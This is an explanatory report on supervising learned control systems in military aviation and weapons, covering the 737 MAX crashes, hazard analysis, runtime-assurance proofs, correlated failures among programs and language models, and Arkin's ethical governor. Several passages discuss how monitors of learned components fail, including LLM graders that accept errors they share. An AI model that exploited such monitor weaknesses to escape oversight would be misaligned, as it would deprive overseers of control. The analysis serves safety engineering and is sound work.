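Mechanics had replaced Flight 610's left sensor the day before the crash, and the replacement read 21 degrees higher than the right-hand sensor. A repair company had most likely miscalibrated it, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation. At low speed, each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could move it back with switches, but this also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later.

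If pilots undid only part of each movement, the stabiliser therefore ended up further nose-down every time. If they reversed 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, a stabiliser that started at neutral would reach its nose-down limit of 4.2 degrees during the fifth activation. The captain of Flight 610 corrected enough to stay in control, then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too small. The force needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

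The crew had little chance to work out the cause. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from lift-off, and its noise may have hidden the sound of the wheel that turns when the stabiliser moves. The airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. An alert meant to warn of disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work. Neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. Pilots had learned to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement, but MCAS moved it intermittently.

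The night before, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They took three minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to decide to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. When the captain restored power, the nose-down commands resumed almost at once, so the captain cut it again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported the instrument faults but not the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. The switches were back in their normal position, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

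#### Why one sensor seemed enough

KNKT traced the reliance on one sensor to Boeing's hazard assessment. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which allowed a probability of up to one in 100,000 and did not require a detailed analysis of single failures. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, the original limit, and did not reproduce the false sensor reading or the resulting alerts. Engineers discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to undo each movement completely.

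The investigators concluded that the rating should have been "hazardous", which requires a failure probability below one in 10 million and generally means using two sensors. They estimated that a sensor fails once per million hours, based on one failure in a fleet that had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft. One failure is too few to measure a rate well, but if the estimate is roughly right, the sensor was reliable enough for the rating Boeing chose but not for a "hazardous" rating.

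The second crash involved a different sensor fault. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, probably a bird. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reported that the Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. According to AviationPros, the American and French authorities did not dispute Boeing's role but said that pilot error had also contributed. The NTSB added that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash. Telling operators about the hazard was not enough to prevent a second accident.

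#### What carries over to military aircraft

Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so the 21-degree error would not have activated it. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

Comparing sensors and checking the total effect of repeated interventions are good practice for a military supervisor too. Engineers also need to redo the hazard analysis whenever they give the supervisor more authority. Boeing reviewed its assessment after raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but did not update all the safety documents, so some FAA specialists may not have known about the change.

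The rest of the MCAS remedy is harder to apply to a supervisor. An airliner can fly without MCAS, so switching it off is safe when the sensors disagree. A supervisor that switches itself off leaves the unverified learned component in charge. It needs another response, such as using the more cautious reading or handing control to a backup that does not depend on the disputed sensor. The learned component also must not be able to overrule the supervisor the way pilots can now overrule MCAS.

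### Looking for unsafe interventions before the first flight

The MCAS software did what Boeing had designed it to do. The accidents came from the combination of a false reading, a powerful command and pilots who did not react as Boeing had assumed. Analysts who look only for broken parts can miss such combinations.

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on commands instead. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then work out how each unsafe command could arise and write requirements to prevent it.

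Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied this method to a proposed flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft, either the X-62A or a Learjet, into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A safety filter would keep the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence. The wingman would also have automatic safety trips and a safety pilot on board. The requirements for the filter's output address four kinds of unsafe action.

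| Unsafe action by the filter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Passes on a command that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of its airspace | Correct the command |
| Corrects it with a manoeuvre that is dangerous in itself | Stay within the limits of the structure, the flight envelope and the human body |
| Intervenes when there is no danger | Activate only when necessary |
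| Develops a fault or cannot find a safe command | Warn the pilot and signal the control switch, which automatically gives the pilot control |

Other requirements concern the information the filter receives. The lead aircraft sends its position to the wingman, and both aircraft must check that the values are plausible. The wingman must also tolerate small delays. If it is closing at 20 metres a second, a report that is half a second old puts the lead 10 metres farther away than it is. The analysis lists loss of GPS as a possible cause of both a collision and a departure from the airspace, so it is a common-cause failure for the filter's two functions.

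The analysis also found that changing the supervisor's settings can be dangerous. If the crew sets a new geofence during the flight, the wingman could already be too close to the new boundary to avoid crossing it. The system must check the new boundary before sending it to the filter, and the safety pilot should be flying during the change. A similar check applies whenever the crew switches on the network and its filter.

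One supervisor can also trigger another. If the filter commands a hard swerve to avoid the lead, the swerve could exceed a safety trip's limit and pass control to the pilot mid-manoeuvre. Engineers have to keep the filter's manoeuvres inside those limits, and Hobbs and colleagues left open how much room this would take.

The analysis also leaves engineers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. It covers two aircraft in daylight and good weather, with no opponent. Many of its requirements end with either a contingency plan that has yet to be written or a takeover by the safety pilot, which would not be possible on an uncrewed wingman.

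### What a proof of the switch covers

Hazard analysis finds requirements, and mathematical proof can show that a design meets some of them. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify the switching logic of the Simplex architecture. The NASA team proved that the machine always stays safe if engineers can establish three things:

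1. At the start, the machine is safe, and either the monitor allows the primary controller to fly or the backup controller is able to take over.
2. Between one check and the next, the primary controller cannot make the machine unsafe. If it leaves the region the monitor allows, the backup can still take over.
3. Once the backup takes over from such a state, it keeps the machine safe for as long as it is in charge.

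The primary controller can be a neural network, but engineers still need to know how far it could take the machine between checks. In the descent example with the faulty altimeter, the second condition is false because the backup can no longer recover when the monitor reacts at a true height of 165 metres. The theorem therefore does not apply to that aircraft.

#### Calculating the switching distance

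One of the NASA examples is a drone that must stay more than a distance *D* behind another. Both fly at speeds between *V*min and *V*max, the follower can brake at a rate *A*, and the monitor checks the gap at least every τ seconds. In the worst case, the follower is at top speed and the leader at minimum speed, so the gap closes at *w* = *V*max − *V*min. The gap shrinks by *w*τ before the next check and by *w*²/2*A* during braking. The backup must therefore take over when the gap falls to

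*D* + *w*τ + *w*²/2*A*

With speeds between 10 and 30 metres a second, braking at 5 m/s², a check every half-second and a minimum gap of 20 metres, the total distance is 20 + 10 + 40 = 70 metres.

The formula printed in the paper gives only 59 metres. It also gives a shorter distance when checks are less frequent, so it appears to contain a mistake. A follower that used it could end up 9 metres behind the leader instead of 20. The version in the theorem prover may well be right, because the prover should reject a distance that is too short. But an aircraft runs code that people write from such formulas, so engineers also have to show that the code matches what the prover checked.

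#### Returning control

The basic rule does not require the supervisor to return control, so a supervisor that took over on its first flight and never gave control back would satisfy it. Slagel and colleagues therefore proved a second rule for systems with a separate condition for switching back. In another of their examples, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft, and the primary controller resumes once that aircraft is safely behind. A third rule establishes that the backup can bring the machine back to a state in which the primary controller is allowed to fly, but not that it always will.

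Engineers have to justify the assumptions behind a proof by showing that the sensors are accurate enough, the checks happen on time, the speeds stay within the stated bounds and the backup flies as the model predicts. They also have to choose the right property to prove. A theorem prover could have shown that MCAS never moved the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in one activation. That was true on the Lion Air flight, but it did not prevent the crash because MCAS activated repeatedly.

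### Missed dangers and needless interventions

Having the supervisor act earlier makes late interventions rarer but unnecessary ones more common. Suppose the altimeter's error varies between dives, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 metres. In an ordinary dive, the learned component starts to level off at 245 metres, while still descending at 100 metres a second. The table shows how the buffer affects both kinds of mistake, assuming the least favourable timing of the checks.

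| Buffer (m) | Trigger height (m) | Too late in a dangerous dive | Needless in an ordinary dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 200 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 215 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 45 | 230 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 60 | 245 | 0.003% | 50% |

Even with the 30-metre buffer, most of the supervisor's interventions may be needless, because dangerous dives are much rarer than ordinary ones. If the learned component fails to pull out of one dive in 1,000, then 10,000 dives will include ten dangerous ones. The supervisor will intervene in those ten and in about 230 ordinary dives, so roughly 96% of its interventions will be needless. An operator who sees this may reasonably conclude that the supervisor is a nuisance and switch it off.

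Increasing the buffer from 30 to 45 metres cuts the risk of a late recovery to about a seventeenth of its previous level, but raises the number of needless interventions per 10,000 dives from about 230 to about 1,600. If operators respond by switching the supervisor off for more than about 2% of dives, the larger buffer leads to more crashes than the smaller one.

A more accurate altimeter avoids much of this trade-off. If engineers halve the standard deviation to 7.5 metres and keep the 30-metre buffer, both kinds of mistake fall to about 0.003%. Improving the measurement therefore often helps more than adjusting the threshold.

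Removing the off switch would stop operators from disabling a good supervisor, but also from disabling a faulty one. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before the crash landed safely because they could cut off the stabiliser's motor. The aircraft was dangerous again once the switches were back to normal, and the maintenance log did not mention that the crew had used them. A military supervisor could record every shutdown automatically and stay off until an engineer has found the cause. If the learned component is not safe to fly without the supervisor, the aircraft would have to stay on the ground until then.

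Operators also need to know why the supervisor has acted. In the Have Leash design, the crew can see whether the filter is active, intervening, switched off or faulty, and they can turn it off or adjust its settings. The operator of an uncrewed aircraft might see only that it has turned away from its task. Without knowing which monitor acted and what its sensors showed, the operator cannot tell whether the supervisor prevented an accident or responded to a false alarm.

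## How much protection does each further layer add?

A second safeguard can catch dangers that a supervisor misses. How much protection it adds depends largely on whether it fails in the same situations as the supervisor.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose two safeguards each miss one danger in 100. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss only one danger in 10,000.

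Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a faulty altimeter they share. Both safeguards then miss 0.001 of all dangers because of the shared cause. Each also misses 0.009 for other reasons, and the chance that both miss the same danger this way is about 0.009², or 0.000081. Together the two safeguards miss 0.001081 of dangers, or one in 925. A third safeguard with the same shared weakness reduces this to about 0.001 + 0.009³, or one in 999.

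| Share of misses with a common cause | Two safeguards miss | Three safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause the safeguards share, halving that percentage would improve protection far more than adding a third safeguard. At 5%, two safeguards would both miss about one danger in 1,700.

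The same problem affects the earlier estimate of one accident in 10 million hours for a supervised aircraft. The learned component in that estimate issued an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours. If 1% of those commands result from a false reading that also causes the supervisor to let them through, the rate rises to about one accident in 100,000 hours.

Testing each safeguard separately does not reveal a shared cause of failure. By the earlier rule, if each safeguard goes 300 trials without a miss, engineers can claim a miss rate of at most one in 100 for each. If they assume the safeguards fail independently, they can multiply the two rates and claim one in 10,000 for the pair. To check that assumption, they would have to test the pair together in about 30,000 trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude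 that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

The best-known test of independence concerns N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar echoes to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor.

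The students could consult textbooks but not one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, more than one program would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been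 independent.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at the end, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

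The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it.

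#### The experiment repeated with AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

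Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counts 426 shared failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. Since there were 429 inputs in total, at least 416 of them must have caused two or more programs to fail in each language.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. However, of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, while the others failed about 416 times each, more often than an average single program. Whether voting helped therefore depended mainly on which programs were in the group, and engineers would not know which groups would help before testing them.

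#### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Buying models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

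Shared errors matter if one learned component is to check another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some of their confident errors. All four models tested got the same six of 46 science questions wrong.

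Some differences between models seem to reduce correlated failure. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much better a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Answers that share many patterns compress well together. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, the least similar pairs had 48% less correlated failure, after correcting for chance, than the most similar pairs, but still failed together more often than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect.

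All these studies tested language models on written questions, so their figures do not apply directly to networks that interpret camera images. But they show that engineers need to measure shared errors on the actual task, and that getting two systems from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent.

### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Diverse software has a better record in service than these experiments might suggest. Airbus airliners use it in their flight controls and, by 2012, had apparently had no critical failure in the parts that do. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note this record but point out that it is hard to turn into a reliability figure for any particular system. If two complex channels fail with probabilities *p*A and *p*B, the chance that both fail is

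*p*A × *p*B + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. In the example of two safeguards that share a tenth of their misses, the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is about 0.00098, so almost all the risk comes from the term that engineers usually cannot measure.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this term by making one channel so simple that it might contain no dangerous faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler and uses fixed wiring instead of software. Either system can shut down the reactor.

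Let *p*A be the chance that the complex channel fails when needed, and redefine *p*B as the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that some situation exists in which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
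3. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. If *p*A and *p*B are known, a failure of the complex channel on one occasion says nothing about that fact, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

The system's chance of failure is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the limit is one in 100,000.

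In practice, nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. For example, an assessor who sees the complex channel fail a test may start to doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and therefore trust the simple channel less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, continue the work on this problem. The 2012 solution is to add a term *C* for causes that could defeat both channels:

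*C* + *P*A × *P*B

where *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's estimates. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, in line with limits that British assessors place on such claims. With the figures above, the total becomes one in 50,000. Reducing the chance of imperfection from 1% to 0.1% improves it to one in 91,000, and a further tenfold reduction only to one in 99,000. As in the first table, the shared cause soon sets the limit.

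#### What changes in an aircraft

This result supports placing a simple supervisor over a learned component, because mathematical proof and thorough inspection can make it plausible that the supervisor is perfect. The conditions that held at Sizewell are harder to meet in flight, though. Either channel can make a reactor safe by shutting it down, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a needless intervention can itself be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby analyse that kind of failure separately.

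The claim of perfection must also cover the whole channel, including how it processes sensor data. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because a poor algorithm failed to remove false spikes from angle-of-attack readings. That part of the software had no diverse backup, although other parts did.

Both channels can also fail because of the same mistake in their requirements, even if each implements those requirements correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, state that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the software-related accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, to requirements that did not cover all the hazards. A second channel built to the same requirements would not have prevented those accidents.

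### When a guard also needs to recognise things

A rule against flying near people is only as reliable as the component that recognises them, which is probably a neural network. If the supervisor and the planner use the same network and it misses someone, the supervisor will approve a path straight over that person.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares several ways to arrange guards around a learned system. It uses "assured" to mean that engineers have good reasons to believe dangerous failures will be rare enough.

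| Guard | Where its picture of the surroundings comes from | Is the whole system assured? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No guard | No |
| Action guard | The learned system's own perception | No |
| Action guard | A separate, different learned perception system | No |
| Action guard | One picture that combines two different learned systems | Weakly |
| Simple backup guard | Conventional sensors and software | Yes, but it may intervene often and abruptly |
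| Action guard and simple backup | Combined learned picture for one, conventional sensors for the other | Yes, with fewer interventions by the backup |

Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs that end in a simple backup, because no amount of diversity among learned systems gives strong assurance on its own. They also support a learned guard between the main system and the backup, because it can reduce how often the backup is needed. They compare this to a nuclear plant, where a control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive, less frequent.

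A drone's planner might create a danger once every 100 hours, with a learned guard catching 90% of these dangers and a simple backup missing one in 10,000 of those that reach it. The guard reduces the backup's interventions from one every 100 hours to one every 1,000. At best, it also reduces accidents from one every million hours to one every 10 million. But the dangers the guard misses may be the difficult ones, which the backup is also more likely to miss. If the guard misses every danger that the backup would miss, it doesn't reduce accidents at all. The reduction in the backup's abrupt interventions is much more certain, and it gives operators less reason to switch the backup off.

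#### Are a model's guardrails a separate layer?

AI developers often use the word "guardrails" both for training that makes a model less likely to do harm and for filters around the model. A roadside guardrail works independently of the car, but safety training changes the same network that produces the dangerous output, so a failure of the network can also be a failure of the training. In their conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on such changes to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse. Safety training can still make dangerous commands rarer, but engineers should count it as part of the learned component's reliability, not as another layer.

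The word "guardrail" can also draw attention away from better options. Safety engineers commonly use a hierarchy of controls, which puts removing a hazard first, then physical or technical barriers such as guardrails, then warnings and procedures. Bloomfield and Rushby's report gives an example of removing the hazard, in which an autonomous shuttle bus has its own isolated track and so does not need AI to recognise other traffic. A rule that a drone must stay at least 150 metres above the ground would keep it away from most people without having to detect them, but would also rule out missions that require low flight.

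### Where should the layers differ?

Engineers can look for common causes by listing everything that two layers share. The examples in the table include hypothetical ones.

| What the layers share | How one fault defeats both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A false satellite position misleads the planner and the geofence | Give the supervisor another way to measure position |
| Training data | Two networks trained in clear weather both miss vehicles in fog | Train them on different data, or use radar and a simple rule for one |
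| Software | A bug in a shared library affects every monitor that uses it | Write and verify the critical part separately |
| Suppliers | One company misreads a requirement in both products | Use another supplier and have outsiders review the requirements |
| Power and computing | A power failure stops both | Give the supervisor its own supply and processor |
| Authority | One stolen password lets an attacker disable both | Require separate permissions |

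Some of these separations add more protection than others. The experiments with programmers and AI models suggest that changing the supplier or the programming language adds little protection if both layers solve the same problem in a similar way. Having the layers measure different things is more promising. Nuclear protection systems, for instance, often use channels that respond to different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Similarly, a radar altimeter and a stored terrain map are likely to fail for different reasons, whereas two networks that process the same blurred image may both fail because of the blur.

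### What an extra layer costs

More sensors can also create new ways to fail if the system combines their data poorly. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona fatally struck a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based sensor) had detected the pedestrian several seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, partly because it favoured different sensors at different moments, so it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path.

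Layers can also interfere with each other. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple backup detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. To avoid this, the main system has to predict what the backup will do and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre. Engineers therefore have to design the layers together without making them so similar that they fail together.

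Every layer that can intervene on its own also adds false alarms. Suppose each layer misses 1% of dangers and intervenes needlessly in 2% of ordinary situations, and the layers share a tenth of each kind of mistake.

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 100 | 2% |
| Two layers, either can intervene | 1 in 925 | 3.8% |
| Three layers, any can intervene | 1 in 999 | 5.5% |
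| Three layers, two must agree | 1 in 805 | 0.3% |

If any one of the three layers can intervene, adding the third increases needless interventions by almost half and catches hardly any more dangers. The third layer is more useful if two of the three must agree before intervening, because this nearly eliminates false alarms and misses only slightly more dangers. Voting works only for layers that check the same hazard, and the component that counts the votes becomes another potential single point of failure.

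Adding a layer can make a system less safe if engineers trust it enough to accept less reliable components. Knight and Leveson recount that some supporters of N-version programming thought voting would allow each program to be less reliable. One proposal was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. In the table, a third layer that can intervene on its own reduces missed dangers by only about 7%. If engineers accept a learned component that causes 10% more dangers because they have this layer, the aircraft will have more accidents with three layers than with two.

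## Can a supervisor enforce the rules on the use of force?

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but no instrument measures whether someone is a civilian the way an altimeter measures height. Two people in similar clothes may be standing beside similar trucks, one delivering food and the other loading rockets. A person's legal status can also change within minutes, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender.

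Weapons are easier to supervise than flight in one respect, because a weapon does not have to fire. If a supervisor cannot complete its checks, it can usually prevent the weapon from firing. The exception is self-defence, where not firing may also lead to deaths. The supervisor has to finish its checks before the weapon is released, because most weapons cannot be called back.

### Checking one proposed strike

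Suppose a drone is searching for rocket launchers. Its learned component labels a parked truck as a launcher with 97% confidence and proposes a strike.

| Condition | What the supervisor can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The target is inside the approved area | Its coordinates | The position is false |
| The approval is still valid | A clock | The situation has changed since the approval |
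| An authorised commander approved the strike | A digital signature | The commander was misinformed, or someone else controlled the account |
| No listed hospital or school is within 500 metres | A map of protected sites | The site is not on the map |
| The truck is a rocket launcher | The learned component's label and confidence | The label is wrong |
| No civilians are nearby | The learned component's count of people | It missed someone or misjudged who they are |
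| Civilian harm would not be excessive for the military gain | Nothing it can measure | Commanders may reasonably disagree |

A fixed rule can check the first four conditions about as reliably as it can enforce a geofence. For the next two, it can only compare the learned component's own output with a threshold. If that component mistakes a water tanker for a launcher with 97% confidence, a rule that requires 95% will approve the strike. BAE Systems' governance layer would have the same weakness.

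The simple rules can still block strikes on misidentified targets, even though they cannot tell a truck from a launcher. Suppose the network recognises 99% of launchers and mislabels 1% of ordinary trucks. In a region with two launchers and 1,000 trucks, it will flag about two launchers and ten trucks, so five out of six proposed strikes will be wrong. If intelligence places both launchers in a small area with only 20 trucks, and the supervisor rejects every target outside it, only about one in 11 of the remaining proposals will be wrong. The area limit removes most of the errors, but the remaining error rate is still far too high to approve strikes without another check.

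A further check works best if it does not depend on the drone's camera. This spring, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

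### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed the best-known supervisor for lethal force in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), a report funded by the US Army. Its central part, the ethical governor, is named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack.

The governor applies written prohibitions from the law of war and written obligations from the mission's orders and rules of engagement. It permits lethal force only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, so the default is to hold fire. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least civilian harm, and blocks the attack if even that harm would be excessive.

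Three other parts support the governor.

| Part | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical behavioural control | While the robot works out a response | Keeps each behaviour from proposing forbidden attacks in the first place |
| Ethical adaptor | After an attack | Tightens the restrictions if the attack did more harm than predicted |
| Responsibility advisor | Before the mission and when an operator overrides the governor | Explains what the operator is authorising and records who accepted responsibility |

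Behavioural control and the governor apply the same rules at different points, so they protect against a programming fault in one of them but not against a mistake in the rules.

The adaptor changes the system while it is in use, which usually makes a component harder to trust. In a 2009 version by Arkin and Patrick Ulam, it keeps a number called "guilt", which rises when an attack causes more civilian harm than the system had estimated. As guilt passes set thresholds, the adaptor disables one class of weapons after another. Guilt cannot fall during the mission, so the adaptor can only make the robot more restrained. But it depends on an accurate count of the harm, and if the robot does not detect the people it has killed, the adaptor will not restrict its weapons.

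Arkin, Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested a prototype of the governor in simulation in 2009. One scenario was based on a real event in Afghanistan, where American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held their fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. The simulated governor also blocked the attack. This was a useful test of the logic, but it left out the hardest part of the problem, because a cemetery can be marked on a map and the simulation supplied the identity of the people in it.

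#### Criticisms and replies

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants and that better sensors alone would not solve this. The law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and a programmer cannot turn that definition into a test. Arkin agreed that target recognition was not good enough and listed it among unsolved problems.

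Arkin's main reply was that a robot should be compared with real soldiers, who also break the rules. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot has no fear or desire for revenge, and it can risk its own destruction to wait for better information.

This is a fair standard, but to apply it researchers would need error rates for soldiers and machines facing the same decisions, which a survey of attitudes does not provide. The pattern of errors also matters, because a fault in shared software could make every drone in a fleet misjudge the same kind of scene, whereas one soldier's misjudgement may not be repeated by others.

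The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander, since neither could predict the act, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Arkin's responsibility advisor is meant to solve this problem by having a person accept responsibility in advance. That would leave a clear record of who agreed to what, but not of whether the person understood how the weapon would behave, which is the concern behind Sparrow's objection.

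In a 2013 essay, Arkin supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could outperform people at protecting civilians, but opposed a permanent ban. He expected the first acceptable uses to be narrow ones, such as countering snipers. Like a small search area, a narrow use makes the governor's task easier because fewer civilians are present for it to misidentify.

### When a person is the supervisor

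Where software cannot judge identity or proportionality, the usual solution is to have a person approve the attack. Whether this helps depends on how much time the person has and whether they have any information from outside the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had little time and little outside information.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) explains that the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, based on its flight profile and its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The jet probably failed to answer because its equipment had a fault. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles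 from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had limited information about the surrounding airspace because some of its communications equipment had not arrived.

The classification rule was simple and used quantities that a radar can measure. It failed because it inferred identity from speed and flight path, and a friendly jet coming in to land matched its criteria. According to the summary, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

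Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters, so even a failure rate of one in a million could account for two shootings. It recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

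Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to the Navy investigation described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

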